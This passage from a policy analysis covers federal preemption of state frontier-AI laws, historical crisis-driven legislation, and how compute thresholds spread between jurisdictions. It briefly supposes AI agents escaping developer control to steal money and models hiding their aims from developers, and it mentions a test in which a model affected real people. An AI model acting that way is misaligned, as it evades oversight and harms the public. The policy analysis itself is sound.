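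States would keep more power under the bill than under a general ban. The bill preserves their authority over child protection, their own AI purchases, and companies that use models without developing them. State attorneys general could request developers' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal duties, though the US attorney general could pause a state's lawsuit by filing a federal one.

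The bill also seems to leave room for some of the strongest state rules. Its preemption clause covers disclosure duties, outside assessments and incident reports. A release ban like the one New York dropped from its RAISE Act is none of these, and a state law requiring developers to protect their models from theft would not clearly be one either. Developers would argue that such laws upset the balance Congress had chosen, and judges sometimes accept that argument even when a statute does not expressly preempt a rule. But the clause's wording would block modest additions to state disclosure laws more clearly than it would block a release ban.

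A provision outside the preemption clause would displace state law more completely, by making licensed verifiers immune under both state and federal law from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may persuade firms to become verifiers, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Rating agencies had a similar, though narrower, protection before the 2008 crisis, and they fought successfully to keep it.

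### Senate talks and the November proposals

In early September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating their own bill and might introduce it the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether any bill would appear before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

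After the midterm elections, some sponsors moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican from Utah, where Fiefia's bill had died, says it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards.

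Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revision reportedly also lets states keep stronger laws. If the final text does this, the Democratic sponsor of the main House bill will have dropped its ban on stronger state laws within four months.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | Federal duties in return | When preemption would end |
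|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Most regulation of AI | None | After 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Frameworks and outside verification | After 3 years, along with those duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Frameworks, audits, verification of the largest developers, emergency orders | No end date |
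| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care, power to block models | – |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders | – |

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that AI companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say the bill would avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

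So far the patchwork of state laws is small. The three states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest. None of the three laws makes developers publish something that another makes them keep secret, which would be a real conflict. The cost of complying could grow quickly, though, if ten states each required a separate audit by a different method.

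A large state can also make decisions for the whole country, because developers train a model once and usually release it nationally. If California banned the release of a model, its developer might withhold it everywhere, and people in Texas would lose access because of a law they could not vote on. A dangerous model released under one state's weak rules could also harm people in every other state. Both risks are good reasons for Congress to decide whether a model may be released.

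They are weaker reasons for stopping a state from requiring disclosure. If California makes a developer publish more about its safety tests, Texans can read the results and lose very little. The argument for uniformity is therefore strongest for release bans and weakest for transparency rules, but the FRONTIER Act preempts transparency rules and does not clearly preempt release bans.

The federal government also has information that states lack, since its intelligence agencies can use classified information to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help build weapons, and state officials generally can't see the results. A state could write a sensible disclosure law without those results, but it would struggle to decide how much risk was acceptable.

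For people who worry about outdated mandates, the best argument for a federal ceiling is that bad rules are harder to relax when many states have them. Suppose three states require a test that no longer works, and each has an 80% chance of dropping it within a few years. A developer that operates nationally can stop running the test only if all three drop it, which has a 51% chance if they decide independently. With ten states, the chance falls to 11%. States tend to copy one another, so the real chances would be higher, but the problem would remain. Letting states set their own rules raises *u*, the chance that someone strengthens a weak rule, but lowers *r*, the chance that everyone relaxes a bad one.

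A single federal rule would avoid this only if Congress or an agency kept it up to date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department official who set minimum requirements for safety frameworks would have to review them every year and could tighten them without a new statute. Someone who trusted that official to act might accept a federal ceiling on state rules. But each new administration would inherit that power, and if one chose not to use it, the ceiling would prevent states from responding.

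### Two temporary ceilings that became permanent

Two earlier laws suggest that a federal ceiling on state rules may last much longer than its original expiry date. A ceiling with an expiry date looks like a reasonable compromise because states get their power back if Congress doesn't act.

In October 1998, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access for three years. States that already had such taxes could keep them. The ban was meant to give the young industry a few years to grow while a commission studied how to tax online business. Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and several more times from 2014. It let the ban expire twice, once for more than a year, but restored it each time. Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, and the last states with older taxes on internet access had to stop collecting them in 2020.

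By 2016, internet access was no longer a young industry that needed help. But ending the ban would have allowed new taxes on something nearly every household paid for, and few members of Congress wanted to vote for that. The permanent ban shows that a temporary ceiling on state rules can remain after the original reason for it is gone. It isn't clear evidence of lock-in, though, since many people think taxing internet access is a bad idea.

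Credit reporting is a closer parallel because Congress combined preemption with federal duties. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had mostly let states protect consumers more strictly. In 1996, Congress barred them from doing so until 1 January 2004 on certain subjects, such as how quickly credit bureaus must investigate a disputed entry. Lenders wanted the ban to continue, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law making it permanent.

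In exchange, the 2003 law gave every American a free credit report each year, an idea several states had already adopted, and added protections against identity theft. The approaching deadline had given consumer groups some leverage, because lenders needed a new law and the groups did not.

States also kept legislating on matters the ceiling didn't cover. California let people freeze their credit files, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their names, and other states followed. In 2018, after hackers had stolen the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted state laws on them. A narrow ceiling can therefore leave states free to try new ideas, although Congress may extend the ceiling once it adopts those ideas.

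These two cases were chosen because their renewals are famous, so they don't show that temporary preemption always lasts. The Y2K Act of 1999 overrode some state liability rules for computer failures caused by the change of century. It covered only failures before 2003, and Congress let it end, though by then nobody needed it. A fair test would list every temporary preemption law and count how many Congress renewed.

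When the June draft expired after three years, both companies and safety groups would have had a reason to renew the whole package, so its ceiling on state rules would probably have lasted longer. Companies would have wanted to keep the ceiling. Safety groups would have wanted states to regain their freedom, but if Congress did nothing, they would also have lost the federal verification system. They might have won stronger federal duties in return for renewal, as consumer groups won free credit reports. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give them no such deadline to bargain with.

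### California's waiver for cars

Congress compromised between a floor and a ceiling when it regulated car exhaust. California had set its own limits before the federal government did, and carmakers feared that every other state would set different ones. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California ask for a waiver. Under the current Clean Air Act, the EPA must grant one unless it finds, for example, that California does not need separate standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly.

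Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. One state can still try stricter rules, and Congress and the EPA can see how they work before deciding whether to follow. In 2002, California passed the first American law to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused the state a waiver in 2008 but granted it in 2009, and in 2010 the federal government adopted standards that closely matched California's.

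The arrangement depends on federal cooperation. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions cancelling three waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035. California and other states sued the same day.

A similar waiver for frontier AI would limit the number of rules without giving Congress sole control over upgrades. California would be an obvious choice because so many of the leading developers are based there, but a waiver for California alone would have prevented the one clear upgrade that any state has made, Illinois's addition of audits. Congress could instead let any state propose a stricter rule and require other states that want one to copy an approved version. This would still allow experiments like Illinois's, though companies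 might face several versions.

### Preemption in the next Congress

The chance of a strict ceiling has probably fallen since the midterms. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and two of the Democrats most involved in AI legislation are now proposing to let states go further. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

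A federal floor will also be hard to pass. President Trump has tried repeatedly to restrict state AI laws and could veto a bill that protected them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. If neither side can pass its preferred version, no federal statute will stop states from regulating AI. Safety advocates can accept that outcome more easily than companies can, which should give the advocates some bargaining power as long as states keep passing laws.

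If several states add audit requirements or set a standard for safety frameworks in their 2027 legislative sessions, companies will have a stronger reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules, as chemical manufacturers did in 2016. If the states pass nothing new, a federal ceiling would set safety advocates back less than they fear, because the states were not going to strengthen their rules anyway.

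If Congress does pass a ceiling, the best evidence of its effect would be how federal officials respond to the first serious weakness found in the federal rules. Suppose legislators in two or three states had bills ready to fix it and preemption stopped them. If Congress or the Commerce Department made a similar change within a year or two, the ceiling would have done little harm. If federal officials agreed that the weakness was real but still had not fixed it after five years, the ceiling would have locked in a light rule.

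## Whether an AI incident would end light-touch rules

Some people who dislike light-touch AI laws expect legislators to replace them after the first serious AI disaster. Outside AI, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars routinely say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

If that is right, the chance of an upgrade, *u*, is higher than it seems in a year without an incident. But the upgrade would come only after people had been hurt, and legislators might write it badly because they were rushing.

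### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy to find out why Congress takes up some issues and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that develop largely independently: problems, worked-out proposals and politics, which includes the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal ready has a chance to get it passed.

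A policy window can open because a statistic such as the unemployment rate gets worse, or because of a focusing event, a sudden harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) defines a potential focusing event as a rare, harmful event that affects a particular place or community and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much it mattered until later. In his own research, he looked for effects over the following two years.

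Birkland stresses that an event may change nothing. People who want a new law have to argue that the old policy failed and that their proposal would have helped. Their opponents try to slow the process until attention shifts from the disaster to the cost of preventing another. Birkland once thought events mainly helped policymakers learn what the real problem was. He now thinks they also become symbols, which each side interprets to suit its goals. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, safety groups might blame weak laws, while developers might blame the criminals and argue that defenders need better models.

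### Two drug disasters

By the 1930s, many people knew that the US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was too weak. The FDA exhibited dangerous products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, a bill to replace the act spent five years in Congress, according to the FDA's *Part II*.

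In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its toxicity, and the law did not require it to. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children.

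*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that FDA inspectors and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no law.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The disaster got the bill through Congress and made it stronger. A new section required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

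The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies after pregnant women took it in dozens of countries. The United States had only a few cases, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had used the 1938 law to keep asking the manufacturer for better safety data.

Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill in 1961, mainly because he thought companies were charging too much for medicines of doubtful value. The bill was losing support and some of its main provisions when the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Both houses then passed a stronger version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

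The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. The law also required researchers to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. Congress passed the proposal that was ready, even though its main addition, proof of effectiveness, did not address what had gone wrong with thalidomide. The drug did help people sleep, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market.

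### Derivatives before and after the crash

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In May 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all objected. That September, 14 banks and securities firms had to put about $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, to keep it from collapsing. A month later, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules for privately traded derivatives.

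In December 2000, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Their face value worldwide grew from about $95 trillion then to more than $670 trillion by mid-2008. The insurer AIG had insured mortgage securities against default by selling credit default swaps, and it could not meet its obligations when those securities fell in value. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government later committed about $182 billion in all.

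The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ended most of the exemption for swaps. Firms must now report their swaps and put standard ones through clearing houses, which collect collateral from both sides and pay if one of them fails. The act also required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings.

| Law | Disaster | Toll | Proposal before the disaster | Time to a law | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
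| 1938 drug law | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Bill in Congress for several years | 8 months | Proof of safety before sale |
| 1962 drug law | Thalidomide | 10,000 or more babies harmed, few in the US | Bill in Congress since 1961 | 3 months after the US news story | Proof of effectiveness, FDA approval |
| Dodd-Frank rules on derivatives | Financial crash, 2008 | Nearly 9 million US jobs lost | No active bill | 22 months | Clearing and reporting of swaps |

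Congress acted faster when it already had a bill, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But the lack of a bill may explain only part of the delay after the crash. Finance is more complicated, and blame was clearer in the drug cases because each involved a single product. People still argue about how much derivatives contributed to the crash.

### Crises are neither necessary nor sufficient

The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management exposed the danger of unregulated derivatives, yet Congress loosened the rules afterwards. One reason may be that the rescue worked and ordinary people lost nothing.

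Congress can also fail to act after a disaster that everyone sees. Birkland cites an account that the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado triggered another national debate about gun control. A month after the shooting, the Senate voted to require background checks on more sales at gun shows, but the House did not agree, and no law followed. The event was shocking and a proposal was ready, but the opposition was well organised.

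Many laws pass without a disaster. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, studied 25 important US banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Congress passed ten of them during a financial crisis or within two years of one, a rate of about one every two years, and 15 at other times, about one every four years. The crisis laws added more regulation than the others, though one of the three crises had much less effect than the other two.

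Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, used a different measure of a law's importance and found that major securities laws closely followed crises, but banking laws followed them much less closely. Ohlrogge concludes that reformers should not wait for a crisis before proposing changes to banking law.

The laws that follow an AI disaster could also depend on which party controls Congress at the time. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* found that more liberal Congresses tended to pass the crisis laws, so their politics may explain some of the added regulation.

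### Are crisis laws worth having?

The legal scholars Roberta Romano and John Coffee disagree about what to do with laws passed after a crisis. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues that legislators act just when they know least about what went wrong, taking whatever proposals are available because voters and the media want something done. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals. She argues that its rules on company boards and auditors had little support in research and did nothing to help banks survive the crash of 2008.

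Dodd-Frank's clearing rule was a good idea, but Romano notes that it unexpectedly created a new risk for pension funds because of how exchanges handled their collateral. The act also required agencies to write 400 rules, and after a year they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators delegate so much partly to take credit if a law works and blame the agency if it fails.

Romano's other objection is that these laws are hard to undo. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from a Sarbanes-Oxley rule that made auditors check their internal financial controls. She proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years. Before then, an independent panel would judge each law by criteria written into it, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) lists some of the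 reasons she gives for legislators rarely doing this: they don't want to hand control to a later Congress, and they may take an expiry date as an insult.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) thinks the bigger danger is that Congress will do nothing. Banks are rich and well organised, while the people who would gain from safer banks are scattered and mostly not paying attention. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise them. After the crisis, the banks regain their influence, officials enforce the new law less firmly, and Congress weakens it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks putting an expiry date on the law would only help the industry, since agencies and legislators usually correct the worst mistakes anyway.

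Romano replies that the other side is organised too. Unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, and nine of the 15 largest campaign donors from 1989 to 2014 were unions. She also finds Coffee inconsistent for arguing that industry has captured the agencies while trusting them to fix bad rules. A public review in Congress should be harder to capture than technical rulemaking that few people follow.

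The charge of inconsistency isn't very convincing, because an agency under pressure from industry may relax good rules along with bad ones. Congress can overcorrect in the same way. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, argues that Dodd-Frank's original size threshold for the strictest bank supervision, $50 billion, was probably too low, and that the $250 billion Congress chose in 2018 may be too high.

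Romano's point about open review is stronger, but she underrates a risk in her remedy. Congress would have to vote, and if it deadlocked, the law would end.

The later record supports each of them in part. Regulators never adopted Dodd-Frank's limits on bankers' bonuses, and Coffee reports that some banks avoided the law's derivatives rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries. But the law's clearing rule survived, and by mid-2018 clearing houses handled about three-quarters of the world's interest-rate derivatives. Congress has never repealed the basic requirements of the 1938 and 1962 drug laws.

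Coffee thinks a law lasts longer when the public remembers a clear villain and understands how the law would stop another one. A scandal over poisoned children meets these conditions much better than one over a bank's ratio of debt to capital. A law that followed a visible AI disaster might therefore be harder to weaken than one based on a technical account of misalignment. The largest AI developers might also come to defend the law. Romano (2024) quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

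In 2018, Coffee expected European rules to be more stable because no single party controls the EU. The Digital Omnibus makes this less certain, since the EU took just over eight months to postpone its high-risk AI duties.

### The alarms of 2026

AI caused no disaster in 2026 comparable to the sulfanilamide deaths, but several warnings attracted political attention.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability |
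| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models |
| 1 July | The two models return |
| September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction |
| By 1 October | A Republican objection blocks a Senate bill on 45-day government access to frontier models, as companies sign a voluntary accord |
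| By early October | David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigns |

The executive branch changed its practice within about two months of Anthropic's announcement. The new order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in October 2026 that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. Congress passed no law on frontier models in the same period.

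Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. But supporters had not united behind one of them, whereas their counterparts before the 1937 deaths largely had, and bipartisan talks in the Senate stalled in September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone.

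The voluntary accord probably made it easier to object to the 45-day access bill, because opponents could say companies were already cooperating. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

These events are only partial evidence, since a warning prompts much less action than a disaster. But they suggest that the president, who can act under existing powers, will respond first to an AI incident. That could save lives, but it could also reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate, and a president can end such measures as quickly as they began. The export controls, for example, kept the two models off the market for only 19 days.

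The strongest new state law also passed without a disaster to prompt it. The Illinois legislature approved its audit requirement in May with almost no opposition, before the export controls and the resignations.

### Which AI harms could change the law

An AI harm could work as a focusing event only if it were visible, investigators could trace it to a model or developer fairly quickly, and people were still able to respond afterward.

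A cyberattack that closed a state's hospitals for a week would be visible and survivable. It might be hard to trace, because the attackers could have used several models, including open-weight ones that leave no record with their developer. If investigators needed two years to work out what had happened, the policy window might close before they finished.

An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and stole money or damaged a public service would be easier to trace, because the developer's logs would probably show what it did. The AISI cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people came close to such an incident, but the harm was small, and the main result was that AISI changed its own tests.

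An engineered pandemic would be a poor focusing event for AI law, even though everyone would notice it. It would spread over months, and people might never agree that AI had played a part. Years after COVID-19 appeared, US intelligence agencies still disagreed about where it had come from. The worst pandemics, or a permanent loss of control over AI, could also leave no legislature able to respond.

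Other harms would build up gradually, without a single event that forced legislators to respond. AI models might make it harder for young people to find work, for example, or become better at hiding their aims from developers. A worsening statistic, Kingdon's other route, might still prompt legislators to act. The state disclosure laws could help provide such statistics, because California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents that developers report, starting in 2027.

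Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger in the worked example is high and there is a 40% chance that a clear and survivable disaster reveals it in time. Legislators have a 70% chance of strengthening a light rule after such a disaster and a 10% chance without one. The chance of an upgrade, *u*, is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.34. If legislators would relax an unnecessary strict rule nine times in ten, starting with the light rule is better only when *u* is above 0.44, so starting strict is better here. If legislators had a 30% chance of acting on warnings alone, instead of 10%, *u* would rise to 0.46, and the light rule would be slightly better. Someone who wants to start light therefore has a reason to make legislators more likely to act without a disaster.

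A disaster could also cause the opposite problem by leading legislators to write an immature test into law. After a cyberattack, Congress might require every model to pass whatever hacking test was best known at the time. This is less likely if legislators have already debated a better bill. Congress had argued over the 1938 drug law for about four years before the deaths that led to its passage, and the law has lasted well. Drafting strong AI bills that cannot yet pass is therefore useful, especially if they let regulators replace the tests.

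### How to test the claim

Most studies of crisis laws start with the laws and look back for a crisis, so they miss disasters that led to no new law. A better study would list every technological disaster above a certain toll since, say, 1970, including near misses such as Long-Term Capital Management. It would record whether a bill was ready and whether investigators had agreed on the cause, then count how many disasters led to a stronger statute within two years. It would also check each statute again ten years later to test Coffee's claim that enforcement fades.

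The first test for frontier AI will be an incident that kills people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that investigators trace to a particular model. If Congress has not strengthened the law two years later, light-touch rules are much more durable than people who are counting on a disaster to end them believe. If California or New York adds audit requirements in a year without such an incident, that will show that legislators can tighten the rules without a disaster.

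## Whether copying between countries and states fixes early categories

Legislators usually start a new law from someone else's text, so a definition that one government chose in a hurry can end up in the laws of several others. If enough governments share the definition, changing it may become harder, even for those that had no part in choosing it.

### How rules spread

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how companies can spread a rule without any other government adopting it. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If making two versions of its product costs more than making one, it sells the EU version everywhere. It may then ask its own government to copy the rule, so that local competitors bear the same cost.

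Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions for this:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, unlike capital.
- Companies cannot legally, technically or cheaply keep different standards in different markets.

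Governments also copy laws without any pressure from companies. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that EU laws make convenient templates because they are precise, detailed and available in many languages.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow parts of it worldwide, especially its rules for high-risk products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. Making a separate version for Europe could mean changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two systems.

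They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, which they thought was plausible for China and California but much less likely for the US federal government. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter rules than the EU, but they suggested that Californian rules might influence federal ones.

### What the EU has exported so far

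*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. It found that governments addressed similar topics but imposed few duties. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Only the EU and South Korea used a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold. The sample was not random, but it included many of the countries most likely to copy the EU.

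It is less clear whether companies apply the EU's rules elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues contrast two other researchers' views. Christoph argues that AI compliance is easy to divide by market, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so adapting them for each market would be expensive.

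Both arguments seem right about different duties. A company can send a risk assessment only to EU regulators, but it would have little reason to limit its protections against theft of a model's weights to Europe.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still used terms from the EU's data protection law, but that only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, since the AI Act is not mainly about privacy and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on frontier models.

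### How 10²⁶ spread

The most widely copied number in frontier AI law came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that many at the time. The order set the number as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

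President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already used the number in SB 1047, and other legislators later used it too.

| Text | Other tests for the main duties | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None | Report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | Take reasonable care, hire auditors, be able to shut the model down |
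| California SB 53, September 2025 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| South Korea's decree, January 2026 | State-of-the-art technology and a risk of serious, widespread harm | Manage risks and report to the ministry |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Revenue above $500 million | Much the same, plus yearly audits |
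| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending above $1 billion | Publish a framework and hire auditors, with outside verification for the largest |

The main threshold stayed the same while the duties and financial tests changed. Legislators also copied selectively. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data, and none of the later texts in the table includes it.

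CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarities between European and American rules. It thinks the rules developed together because the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Biden's threshold was also a benchmark for EU negotiators, although they set theirs at 10²⁵.

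Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore right that California would matter, but they underestimated the federal government's influence. An executive order that lasted less than 15 months supplied a number that is now in three state laws and a foreign decree. The number spread without the market pressure Bradford describes, because legislators needed one and this one was available.

### South Korea's version

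South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a threshold of 10²⁶, citing "overseas regulatory trends" and the American figure. An attachment compared California's threshold with the EU's lower one. According to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026), a Korean official described the approach as starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

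Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a model must meet all three conditions in the table. In January, the government believed that no model in the world did. Yet xAI's Grok-3 had passed the 10²⁶ compute threshold a year earlier, so the other two conditions must have excluded it. The same threshold can therefore cover several models in California and none in South Korea.

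The penalties are also light. Jie reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, which applies only if a company ignores an order to correct a problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Critics began asking for changes before the law took effect. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank, urged the country to drop the compute threshold and have its AI safety institute test models after release. 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026 in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety, so the law could cover a dangerous model below the 10²⁶ threshold. The threshold was still in place in November, according to ZDNet Korea.

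### Shared words with different meanings

The American laws also share definitions, such as the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries for a "catastrophic risk". New York's first version used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people. CSIS found that New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill all copied California's lower threshold and its inclusion of models that escape their developer's control.

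The definitions of a reportable incident differ more. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's definition would cover any unauthorised access to the weights. A company that used California's definition everywhere would therefore miss incidents that the federal bill would require it to report.

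The EU's list of serious incidents is broader still, and includes harm to a single person, violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment. South Korea's guidelines include harmful or illegal outputs and leaks of personal information, according to Eichen.

Copying can also spread omissions. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues which found that neither California nor the EU had a way to combine related incidents that were each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in the other countries they studied. A developer could have dozens of small failures with the same cause without having to report the pattern.

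### Why a shared category might be hard to change

Companies prefer to build one compliance system. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises developers to create a single programme for all three states. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three laws. If one state changed a definition, companies would have to revise that system or run a separate process for that state.

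This gives companies a reason to oppose any state that moves alone. New York is an example of how a useful category could disappear as a result. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train. Gluck noted that California had no such provision. When Governor Hochul replaced most of the bill with California's text, New York lost the provision covering these models.

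Dropping the provision may not have been a mistake. CSIS suggests that legislators did so because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. But a broader provision could have dealt with that problem, and New York did not adopt one.

International standards could also help fix early categories. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) shows how companies can reuse evidence across the AI Act, the American NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Eichen reports that South Korea may also accept work done under the ISO standard for its impact assessments. If a standard adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and California later changed that definition, its law would no longer match the standard. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Amazon's cloud business has argued that governments should base their AI rules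 on international standards because differing national rules discourage investment.

### Categories that changed before they took effect

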